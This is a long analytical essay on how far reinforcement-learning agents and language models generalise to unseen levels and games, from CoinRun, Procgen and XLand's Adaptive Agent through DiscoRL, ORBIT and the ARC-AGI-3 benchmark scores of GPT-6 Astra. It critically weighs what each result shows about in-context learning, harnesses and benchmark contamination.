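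They trained some agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on new levels throughout, about two million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. They also trained agents with a memory on random mazes up to 25 squares across, where the agent could see only a 9 by 9 patch. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by the deeper of their two main networks.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
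|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

With 16,000 training levels, the performance gap between training and new levels almost disappears in CoinRun but is still 12 points in the mazes. The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the network. After training on 2,000 CoinRun levels, the deeper network solved 91 per cent of new ones, compared with 76 per cent for the simpler network.

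The change from memorising to generalising is clearer in a harder version of the game, which has coins scattered over many platforms. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600 training levels, the score on those levels fell to 10.4 and the score on new ones rose to 8.9. With unlimited levels, both were about 16. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels act as a curriculum, so agents with more levels learn skills that also help them on the training levels. In the regression experiments, by contrast, memorising always gave the lower training error.

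Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They trained a separate agent for each game. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on unseen levels.

Cobbe and colleagues also ran a test with a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in an Atari game. Every episode began on the first level, and the agent advanced only by completing the current one. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general.

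### What an unseen level tests

An agent that scores well on new levels can't have just memorised a list of levels, but it may still have learned a narrow rule. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent can solve every level by running right and avoiding obstacles, even if it ignores the coin. Testing it on more levels from the same program, even billions of them, can't reveal whether it is ignoring the coin.

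Low scores also need a baseline. The agents trained on only 100 levels solved 67 per cent of new ones, but a third of all levels have the lowest difficulty. Comparing that result with the score of an agent that runs right and jumps at random would show how much of it required skill.

CoinRun and most of Procgen don't test in-context learning. The CoinRun agent had no memory, and it got one try at each test level. Cobbe and colleagues designed the Procgen games to need very little memory. An agent can get a perfect score with a fixed policy that never improves with experience, so the scores can't be used to test even the weakest of the three claims about agents that adapt.

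Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that vary levels only by seed. Researchers can't control what a seed changes, so they can choose only how many seeds to train on. The best test set is then the full range of seeds, and testing on a sample only estimates performance across that range. Kirk and colleagues write that if an agent trains on nearly all the seeds and is tested on the few left over, the test measures little "beyond avoiding memorising". They still consider this better than the older practice of testing agents on their training levels.

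They also warn against relying on the generalisation gap, which is the average training return minus the average test return. An agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero. On CoinRun, the simpler network trained on 16,000 levels had a gap of 1.7 points and solved 87.6 per cent of new levels, while the deeper network trained on only 2,000 levels had a gap of 6.9 points but solved 90.9 per cent.

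Their alternative is to let researchers control what varies. Suppose CoinRun had one setting for pit width and another for the number of monsters. Training might use narrow pits with few monsters and wide pits with many. A level with wide pits and few monsters would then combine familiar values in a new way, like an unseen pair in Key-to-Door. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. If pit width and the number of monsters always increased together during training, an agent could not learn that they vary independently, and every kind of generalisation would become harder.

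There is some evidence that the choice of level generator affects how well agents generalize. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier work by Justesen and others, who varied the difficulty between training and test levels and found that agents often overfitted to the training distribution. How well those agents played human-designed levels depended strongly on the program that generated the training levels.

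Still, a test within one distribution can be demanding if the distribution is wide enough. Procgen varies the layout, the graphics and where things appear within each game, while XLand also varies what the player has to do.

### Goals and production rules

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a three-dimensional environment in which each task combines a game, a world and sometimes other players. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues extended XLand and used it to train a network they called the Adaptive Agent. The agent sees a small colour image from its own position and can walk around, pick things up and carry them.

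The world sets the terrain, objects and starting positions, and the game sets the goal, such as holding a black cube. Unlike an agent in Dark Room, the agent is told its goal, and it receives a reward at every step where it meets that goal.

The game also has production rules, each with a condition and a result. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears. If the agent has to hold a purple cube and the world has none, it must find a way to make one. The environment can hide from the agent a whole rule, one kind of object wherever it appears in the rules, or the relation in a condition, such as "near" or "touching".

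To make a game for one player, the program picks a goal and builds a chain of one to four rules that leads to it. It also adds as many as ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up objects that the agent needs. Without the dead ends, an agent could succeed by triggering every rule it came across.

Bauer and colleagues put the number of possible tasks at 10⁴⁰ or more, and most of that comes from combining rules. Four shapes in three colours make 12 kinds of object. With seven possible relations, a rule's condition can take 7 × 12 × 12 = 1,008 forms. Its result can be any collection of up to three objects, which gives 455 possibilities. That makes 1,008 × 455 = 458,640 possible rules, and there are about 1.7 × 10²⁶ ways to choose five of them. The goal, the starting objects and the choice of what to hide can take the total past 10⁴⁰.

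The agent trained on a far smaller pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. It trained for 100 billion steps. Each attempt lasts at least 75 steps, and the curriculum gave the agent 30 attempts each time it picked a task. That allows at most 44 million picks, so the agent met fewer than 0.2 per cent of the tasks even in this pool. Spread evenly, 44 million picks would still give each game nearly 90 visits, mostly in different worlds.

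The conditions in the rules were even more familiar to the agent. The chains contain 2.5 rules on average, so 500,000 games include about 1.25 million rules, not counting the dead ends. If the program used all 1,008 conditions equally often, each would appear about 1,200 times. An unseen game is therefore nearly always a new combination of conditions that the agent has met before.

### What the agent did with repeated attempts

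Bauer and colleagues trained the agent as in RL², giving it one to six attempts at each task. The world reset to its starting state after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory.

The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same program. Bauer and colleagues made sure that none of the games or terrains had appeared in training. The test tasks were therefore outside the training support, but only in the same weak sense as goal squares left out by hand in Dark Room.

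Each task's score was the agent's reward on the last attempt, divided by the best reward of a copy of the agent trained further on the test tasks. The agent scored higher on more than 80 per cent of the tasks when it had more attempts. The biggest improvement came with the second attempt, but scores continued to rise up to 13 attempts, more than the agent had in training. This is strong evidence that the agent adapts, which is the weakest claim. A recurrent network of the same size, without the attention mechanism that lets a transformer look back at particular memories, did much worse.

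Bauer and colleagues also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand. In one, called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One of two hidden rules creates the cube, and the other destroys the objects needed to make it. When given only one or two attempts, the agent tried different combinations of objects and reached either the solution or a dead end. Bauer and colleagues call this "hypothesis-driven exploration". With more attempts, the agent collected the right objects more directly, and after eight it did nearly as well as the copy with extra training.

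The researchers compared the agent with 100 human players on the same 30 tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks, then each had a set number of attempts at every test task. The agent's median score rose about as fast as the players', or faster, particularly over the first few attempts.

The comparison is about speed at test time, not prior knowledge. The agent's training amounts to at least a century of real-time play, while the human players had a lifetime of experience handling real objects. The players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. A more serious problem is that Bauer and colleagues chose the agent's training settings based on its performance on hand-written tasks. The agent never trained on these tasks, but they influenced which version of it was compared with the human players.

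### More tasks and more varied worlds

Bauer and colleagues also trained agents on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. Agents of the same size did better on the test tasks when trained on the pool of 25 billion. The difference was most visible at the 20th percentile, the score an agent reaches or exceeds on 80 per cent of tasks, and it was greater for the larger of the two networks.

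This is reasonable evidence that a bigger pool helps, but the bigger pool had both 12.5 times as many worlds and ten times as many games, so the improvement could have come from either.

Another experiment kept the number of tasks roughly constant and reduced the variety of worlds. One pool combined 50,000 games with 4,000 terrains, for 200 million tasks. The other combined 50,000 games with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects in a single empty room, for 250 million tasks. With the empty room, scores fell when the network grew beyond 42 million transformer parameters, whereas with varied terrain they kept improving up to at least 75 million.

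The result fits the regression experiments, where the spread of the tasks mattered as well as their number. But the comparison is confounded, because the agents started by imitating different teacher networks and each group was tested on its own kind of world. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of the tasks.

Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than agents trained with a curriculum that favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. The size of the task pool is therefore a poor guide to what an agent learned from.

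### Is this better evidence than Dark Room?

XLand gives considerably stronger evidence of a general learning algorithm than Dark Room does. In most XLand tasks, Marks's rule of returning to the last reward doesn't work, because the object that brought the reward disappears when the world resets, so the agent has to make it again. The table lists some simple strategies and how far the XLand results rule them out.

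| Strategy | Ruled out? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remember solutions to the training tasks | Yes | The test games and terrains are new |
| Set off every rule | Mostly | Dead ends use up objects the agent needs |
| Return to the last reward | Mostly | It still works when the goal object is there from the start |
| Repeat the whole of the last successful attempt | Partly | It can't find the first solution or a faster one |
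| Try new combinations and repeat those that helped | No | Every game uses the same kind of rule |

The last strategy deserves the most attention because it looks so much like forming and testing hypotheses. Suppose a world contains six objects and the agent has to bring the right two together. There are 15 pairs, so an agent that tries a new pair each time will find the right one after eight tries on average, and it then remembers that pair. This is very similar to the spiral search in Dark Room, but with pairs of objects instead of squares.

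It is still a much better strategy than the spiral. The agent has to remember what each combination did, avoid those that destroyed something useful, sometimes combine four rules in the right order, and find its way around unfamiliar terrain. But training can teach it that objects change when they meet other objects and that it can produce the goal object this way, which leaves it to find out at test time which rules apply. This is task inference over a very large family of tasks, and it is closer to learning than choosing among 81 squares is.

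The hand-written tasks could separate some of these strategies. In one task, only one of three spheres creates the goal object when held, and the agent has time to reach only one sphere per attempt. An agent with no memory succeeds a third of the time on every attempt. An agent that picks at random until it succeeds, and then repeats that choice, succeeds 56 per cent of the time on the second attempt and 70 per cent on the third. If it also rules out the spheres it has tried, those rates rise to 67 and 100 per cent. Scores that followed this last pattern would show that the agent learns from failures as well as successes.

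Bauer and colleagues offer other evidence that the agent isn't just following a simple strategy based on its previous attempt. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13. Those trained with up to 24 improved for longer, especially with a longer memory, in sessions that could last more than half an hour. The conclusion seems right, but an agent that works through a long list of combinations also benefits from a long memory.

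One result fits less well with the idea that the agent experiments deliberately. The agent knew how many attempts it had left, but its first-attempt scores were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight. If it had been giving up early reward to gather information, its first score should have been lower with eight. Bauer and colleagues say this might be the best policy in XLand. It might also result from training, which counted the rewards from every attempt but gave less weight to later ones. In many of these tasks, the agent earns nothing until it finds a solution, so it gives up very little reward by exploring.

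### Where the agent failed

Failures on the hand-written tasks give a better idea of how far the learned algorithm generalizes. In Spacer Tool, the agent has to use a third object to push two others together, because touching or lifting either of the two destroys it. People could solve this task, but the agent couldn't. Bauer and colleagues note that XLand tasks hardly ever require using an object as a tool.

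The agent also failed after watching a human expert solve Spacer Tool from a first-person view. Even with a demonstration, it failed at a related task that requires turning an object into something safe to carry and then turning it back. Bauer and colleagues suggest that these tasks are too far from the training distribution. The copy of the agent with extra training also failed at both, so they may be hard for a network of this kind, but in either case the agent's learning algorithm did not work on them.

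The agent could use demonstrations of more familiar tasks. When a solution needed one or two production rules, it usually copied the demonstration immediately. With three or more, it tended to remember only some of the rules and went back to exploring.

Moeini and colleagues cite the Adaptive Agent as evidence that generalisation beyond the training distribution improves with larger models and more varied experience. This claim overstates the main result, since the same program generated both the 1,000 test tasks and the training tasks. The hand-written tasks test the claim better, and results on them were mixed.

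None of this shows that the network is a learned optimizer. It does contain a component that predicts rewards, values and actions up to four steps ahead, but its designers built that in as part of the training method, so it is not a search process that training discovered. Like the spiral walker, the agent could find solutions without comparing plans internally.

### Tests in open environments

Kirk and colleagues noted in 2021 that XLand is not open source, which makes DeepMind's results hard for others to check. A useful first step would be to run a scripted agent that tries untested combinations and repeats those that helped. If it got most of the Adaptive Agent's score in XLand, that score would be much weaker evidence of a general algorithm. Bauer and colleagues describe a similar comparison in Alchemy, an earlier environment that inspired XLand's production rules, where a small transformer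 did only slightly better than a random heuristic.

Vintix II did poorly on most held-out problems in Kinetix, an open physics environment. Those failures are little evidence about whether DeepMind's method would work there, because Vintix II learned from demonstrations, not from reinforcement learning on a huge pool of generated tasks.

XLand-MiniGrid, an open grid-world version of XLand's goals and rules, could support the controlled split that Kirk and colleagues recommend. Researchers could leave one relation, such as "touching", out of every training rule and then test agents on games that depend on it. They would need to hide the test games' rules from the agent, because otherwise it would receive a code for the relation that it had never learned to interpret. Success would show that the agent can discover a kind of rule missing from its training, which testing it on new combinations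 of familiar conditions cannot show.

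## Held-out games: from Atari to ARC-AGI-3

Algorithm Distillation was never tested on a game absent from its training, though many readers thought it had passed such a test. Several groups have since left whole games out of training. Their agents usually get some help with the new game, such as recordings of an expert or pretraining text that may explain the rules, which limits what their success can show.

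### Learning a game from an expert's example

In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 12 of the 16 Procgen games and tested it on the other four. In Bigfish, a training game, the agent eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. In Ninja, a test game, it jumps between ledges, dodges bombs or destroys them with throwing stars, and collects a mushroom. Each test game is a held-out task family rather than a new level of a training game, and it lies outside the training support. Raparthy and colleagues also split MiniHack, a collection of dungeon tasks, into 12 tasks for training and four for the main test.

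In training, the transformer received several recorded episodes from one level and had to predict the expert's actions. To test it, the researchers froze its weights, gave it recordings of an expert playing a level of a new game, and let it play the same level. It received up to seven recordings in MiniHack and up to four in Procgen, and its scores generally rose with more recordings.

But the Procgen scores stayed low. Reaching the goal in Ninja or Jumper earns 10 points, and the network averaged at most about 4 in Ninja and 5 in Jumper, even after being given an expert demonstration of the level.

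Like the prompted tests of Vintix II, this test measures imitation, not learning by trial and error. Here the network's input contained no rewards, so it had no feedback on how well it was doing when it played for itself.

Raparthy and colleagues also wrote a narrow rule and measured its score, which few of the other studies did. The rule looks up the current state in the recording and copies the expert's action. It would play a deterministic game perfectly, so they made the games sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, which takes the agent to states that aren't in the recording. The network beat the rule on all four MiniHack tasks but only about matched it on Plunder, one of the Procgen games. The network can apparently adapt an expert's example to a somewhat different situation.

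They then compared the network's score on eight unseen MiniHack tasks with how often it copied the expert in states that appeared in the recording. On Labyrinth and Memento-F2, it copied often and scored well. On MazeWalk-15 and MazeWalk-45, it scored fairly well but seldom copied. It had trained on MazeWalk-9, a smaller version of the same task, so it was probably using what it already knew. MazeWalk-15 and MazeWalk-45 make up half of the main MiniHack test, and they are closer to new levels than to new games. On Memento-F4, the network copied well but scored badly because it couldn't recover from small mistakes. On Lava-Crossing, it neither copied nor scored well.

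Several properties of the training data affected the results. The first was what Raparthy and colleagues call trajectory burstiness, which means that a training sequence contains at least two episodes from the same level. The earlier episode then helps the network predict the later one, so training rewards it for using its context. A demonstration helped most when every training sequence had this property. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained on single episodes scored −0.32 on Labyrinth after one demonstration, while one trained on sequences of several episodes scored 0.78.

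Randomness in the training games also seemed to help. Networks trained with randomly repeated actions scored 0.96 on a deterministic Labyrinth and 0.85 on a random one, compared with 0.82 and 0.71 for networks trained without randomness. Raparthy and colleagues suggest that in a deterministic game, the episodes in the context are exact copies of the one to be predicted, so the network learns only to copy. Each result comes from three runs and varies by as much as 0.17, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

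More training levels helped up to about 30,000, and larger networks helped up to about 30 million parameters. More training tasks also helped, but the benefit had levelled off by 12. The experiments covered only one, eight and 12 tasks, so a much larger collection might still help.

Raparthy and colleagues, in their comparison with earlier work, list Algorithm Distillation as generalising only to new rewards from the same distribution. This matches Marks's reading of the Dark Room results.

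### DiscoRL and a learning rule in its own network

If a transformer contains a learning algorithm, that algorithm is hard to separate from everything else the transformer has learned. DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025, *Nature*) avoids this problem by putting the algorithm in a separate network, called the meta-network. The agents learn by changing their weights, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the meta-network determines how those weights change.

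An agent with weights θ produces a policy and some extra predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance. The meta-network, with weights η, takes the agent's predictions and rewards and defines a loss L. The agent then takes a gradient step of size α:

θ ← θ − α ∇_θ L_η(θ).

Oh and colleagues ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment, all using the same meta-network. They estimated how well the agents performed after their updates, written J here, and changed the meta-network to improve it:

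η ← η + β ∇_η J(θ).

The performance J depends on η because the meta-network determines how θ changes. The meta-network and its update rule start out random, but over time the rule becomes a stronger and faster learning algorithm. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also learned a complete update rule, including what the agent should predict.

The first DiscoRL rule, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games. One reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its interquartile mean on Atari as 13.86, higher than the scores of earlier hand-designed rules. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is human play. But the 13.86 is a training score for the rule, because the rule was trained on the same 57 games, even though each agent started from scratch.

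The tests on other benchmarks are better evidence of generality. Oh and colleagues used Disco57 to train new agents on Procgen and on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. They then added these 46 environments to the Atari games and learned a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report good performance in environments with "radically different observations and action spaces", and say that the method improves when the training environments are more numerous, diverse and complex. It also improves with more experience, so the difference between the two rules may not come from variety alone.

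They call these tests "zero-shot", meaning that the rule needs no further training. But each agent still learns its new game from scratch by updating its weights, so DiscoRL is not evidence that a frozen network can learn a new game.

Its advantage is that the rule's generality is much easier to test. A new agent starts with random weights, so it knows nothing about the game. The meta-network receives predictions and rewards, not the screen, so it has no obvious way to store where a particular key is hidden. The agent must therefore learn almost everything about the game from its own experience. But in a transformer trained on Dark Room, the same weights hold both the layout of the room and any general learning algorithm, so either could explain a success.

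Researchers can also replace the learned rule with a standard one such as PPO, keeping the agent, game and amount of experience the same. The difference in score then measures what the learned rule contributes. They can also move the rule to an agent with different controls or a larger network, as Oh and colleagues did.

Passing such tests is still less impressive than it may sound, because Oh and colleagues built gradient descent into the agents, and hand-designed rules using gradient descent already work on a wide range of games. The learned rule should be judged by how much better it does than those rules. It is also hard to say how much of the result is due to DiscoRL's particular design. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that there has been "a severe lack of comparison" between methods of learning such algorithms.

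DiscoRL's meta-network defines an objective for the agent, but the designers supplied the gradient descent that searches for better weights, so DiscoRL isn't evidence of a learned optimizer either.

### ORBIT and the games in the pretraining text

A language model can play almost any game that someone can describe in text, so it doesn't have the Dark Room network's problem with unfamiliar inputs. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to learn from repeated attempts at a game, using a method they call ORBIT.

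The model trained on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock paper scissors against an opponent with a fixed bias. It made three attempts at each instance and kept the earlier attempts in its context. The hidden part of the game, such as the positions of the mines, stayed the same across the three attempts. Training rewarded the model for the number of successful attempts, so it could benefit from using the first attempt to collect information for the other two.

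Lin and colleagues tested the models on 256 instances each of Maze and Mastermind. In Maze, the model sees only the squares around it and has nine moves to find the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per attempt to find a hidden sequence, with feedback after each guess. The table shows how often the eight-billion-parameter model succeeded on the third attempt. The middle row shows an ordinary reinforcement learning baseline, trained on the same games but rewarded for single attempts.

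| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate also rose from each attempt to the next in both games, while the baseline's rate soon levelled off or fell. This is good evidence that training over several attempts taught the model to use the earlier ones.

The two test games, which Lin and colleagues call "entirely unseen", were unseen only in the final stage of training. Qwen3 had already been trained on an enormous collection of text that very likely included descriptions of both games. Mastermind is a well-known board game, and Donald Knuth published a strategy in 1977 that solves the standard version in at most five guesses. Maze-solving methods are at least as easy to find. The model may therefore have learned the rules and a good strategy before ORBIT began, and Lin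 and colleagues report no check for this in the main text.

All three models in the table had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain the differences between them. But it could explain why so little further training was enough. The 100 training steps on five games may have taught the model to carry information from one attempt to the next, and the model may have combined this with strategies described in its pretraining data. Instructions in the prompt to use information from earlier episodes to succeed faster also encouraged it to carry information over.

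Keeping notes between attempts helps a lot in Mastermind. A model that starts over has three guesses on each attempt, but one that keeps its notes can treat the three attempts as a single game with nine guesses, without understanding Mastermind any better.

The training and test games also overlap somewhat. In both Wordle and Mastermind, the player has to find a hidden sequence from feedback about which parts are correct and which are in the wrong place. But the baseline had also trained on Wordle, and it did slightly worse on Mastermind than the untrained model. Familiarity with Wordle therefore can't by itself explain ORBIT's gain, though it may have helped once the model was carrying its notes forward.

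The evidence on exploration is weaker. After failing its first attempt at a maze, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new squares on its second, compared with 1.64 for the untrained model. But the baseline, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, visited 4.11, so about four fifths of the increase came from that kind of training.

Lin and colleagues also report that the 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much larger model. In their model-size experiments, they chose the checkpoint with the highest third-attempt success on the test games, which favours their own models. If the comparison with GPT-5.2 used the same checkpoint, the match is less impressive.

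A stricter test would use a game that nobody had described before. For example, Lin and colleagues could keep the look of Mastermind but make the feedback count something unusual, without telling the model what. The published strategies would then be useless, and the model could succeed only by learning the new rule.

### How ARC-AGI-3 makes its games different

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes a benchmark of new, purpose-built games. Each game appears on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the agent can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do, infer the goal and reach it. Nothing moves between its turns, so quick reactions don't matter.

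The Foundation set up its own small studio to write the games. The games require only very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols like a picture of a key. Every game combines several mechanics. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

Designers also had to make each game different from existing video games and from one another. To check this, the Foundation asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions put together. Written with |P| for the length of a program, two games A and B are probably too similar if

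|P_AB| ≤ ½ (|P_A| + |P_B|).

This is one of the few explicit tests of whether two tasks are distinct, and under it Dark Room is one game with 81 settings, one for each goal square. A 40-line program that searches the room and returns to the reward works for any two goal squares. Two separate copies would have 80 lines, so the joint program is 50 per cent shorter.

But the test rules out only near duplicates. Suppose two games have 1,000-line solutions that share 900 lines. A joint program needs 1,100 lines, which is 45 per cent shorter than the two separate solutions combined, so the games count as distinct. A joint program also has to solve the harder game, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for that game alone. If the separate solutions are as short as possible, only games with practically the same solution can fail. Passing therefore shows that two games are not the same,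 but gives very little information about how different they are.

Automated checks excluded games that an agent could win by luck. They required that a million random steps beat no level after the first, and the general limit for a random player was one win in 10,000 tries. First levels could be easier, and a random player wins the opening level of one public game about once in 355 tries.

Ten members of the public then tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. So the claim that humans can solve every game means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

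### Public games, private games and harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately out of distribution, with limited overlap in mechanics. Outsiders can't tell whether the private games also lie outside a language model's training support, because they can't inspect its training data.

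Scores on the public games are very weak evidence of learning. To demonstrate this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 by replaying human moves. The Foundation never reports public scores on its official leaderboard. The public games are still convenient for developing a harness, the software that passes observations to a model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. *VISTA* (2026) evaluates a visual harness on them with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

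An early experiment showed how specialised a harness can become. Researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the rest, which they had not seen. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0 per cent with and without the harness. The Foundation concluded that the right handcrafted strategy could let a model solve some of these games but didn't transfer to others. In March 2026, it therefore decided to publish official scores for models run without any specialised harness.

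### Counting actions

The score rewards an agent for learning quickly. If a level took a person h actions and the agent a actions, the agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)².

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An agent that needs twice as many actions scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. (As printed, the formula allows a maximum of 132 per cent, though the accompanying text and *VISTA* both give 115.)

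Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1 to 5, and the game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose an agent finishes the first four levels with twice the human number of actions and fails the fifth. Its score is

0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 ≈ 17 per cent.

If it had been as efficient as people, it would have scored 67 per cent. A total score of 62.7 per cent could therefore mean that an agent solved every level with about 26 per cent more actions than people needed, or that it matched people on some levels and failed others.

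This scoring makes blind search a poor strategy. In the 2025 preview competition, agents earned points for completing levels, and the number of actions only broke ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a limit of up to 96,000 steps per game. The winner, from Tufa Labs, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58 per cent. The runner-up mapped the states it had visited. Both explored as much as they could, hoping to find a winning sequence. Under the new rules, frontier models must stop after using five times the human number of actions on a level, so a long search usually earns nothing.

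However, the benchmark counts only moves in the game, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without penalty. That would reward internal search, but it also rewards anything else that leads to good moves.

### From 0.50 to 99.9 per cent

When the Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1 per cent. The table gives the release scores from the Foundation's revised April paper, followed by later results. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

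| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | No specialised harness | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | No specialised harness | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No specialised harness | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No specialised harness | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort "none" | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

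ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports the main Astra results, which cover the semi-private games. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The run with the adapter cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

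Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with a provider adapter by December. The improvement over 99.9 per cent is too small to mean much.

Memory matters because the games produce a lot of data. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, 100 frames would fill about 410,000 tokens. Any agent that learns in context needs a way to decide what to keep.

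OpenAI had found a similar effect with its previous model, as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports. The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with both settings on.

TNW's news report *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, though the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The correction is right, but the headline goes too far, because the newer model appears to account for more of the improvement than the harness does. If the same two settings tripled Sol's score, it would reach about 23 per cent, still far below what Astra scored without them.

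Unlike the Duke harness, the Provider Adapter uses only general memory settings. It keeps the model's reasoning and shortens its history, which is useful in many kinds of work, and neither setting contains the rules of a game. These settings only help the model use what it has found out, whereas strategies written for particular games can supply part of the solution. The 99.9 per cent result is therefore a fair measure of how well the model and its memory learn together, but the Standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies.

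TNW also reports that on 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens. One likely reason is that the other harness leaves the model with only its notes, so it has to work some things out again.

### What the scores show about learning new rules

The simple strategies that explained earlier results do badly on ARC-AGI-3. An agent can't return to the place where it last found a reward, because completing a level moves it to a different level. It has no expert demonstrations to imitate, and random play is practically certain to fail. To match people's efficiency on a game with hidden rules, an agent almost has to learn something about those rules as it plays.

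According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. That figure presumably refers to the adapter runs or only to levels it completed, because an agent that did so well on nearly every level would have scored far more than 62.7 per cent. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments and in learning them efficiently.

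These results are much stronger evidence that a learning algorithm works beyond a narrow task family than the results from Dark Room or the target-speed tasks. They come close to the test that readers thought Algorithm Distillation had passed.

These scores are less informative about whether the model is a learned optimizer. A player that writes down the rules of a game could use them to compare possible plans, which would count as search. But it could also write down the rules without comparing plans, and a high score doesn't show that the network compared any. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with its reasoning effort set to "none", which suggests that it didn't need to deliberate at length before each move, although it could still have worked things out in its visible replies.

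### What practice on similar games could explain

The Foundation worries about two kinds of overfitting. The first is training or designing a system on the public games and then testing it on those same games, which using private games prevents. The second is preparing a system for this kind of game in general, for instance by training it on a huge number of generated imitations. Keeping the test games secret only partly protects against that.

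*ARC-AGI-3* explains how such preparation could work. A developer asks a model to invent and solve new tasks, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions of tasks, any test task may resemble a training task. The Foundation believes this had already happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning referred to the colours that ARC puzzles assign to numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but not that the developer generated imitation tasks.

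Something similar could have contributed to the later scores on ARC-AGI-3. Three of its games had been public since July 2025, and 25 were public by the March release. The developers of later models had more examples to imitate and more reason to do so. The rapid improvement could reflect better general learning, practice on similar games, or both. Neither ARC Prize's results nor OpenAI's account of the two settings distinguishes between these explanations.

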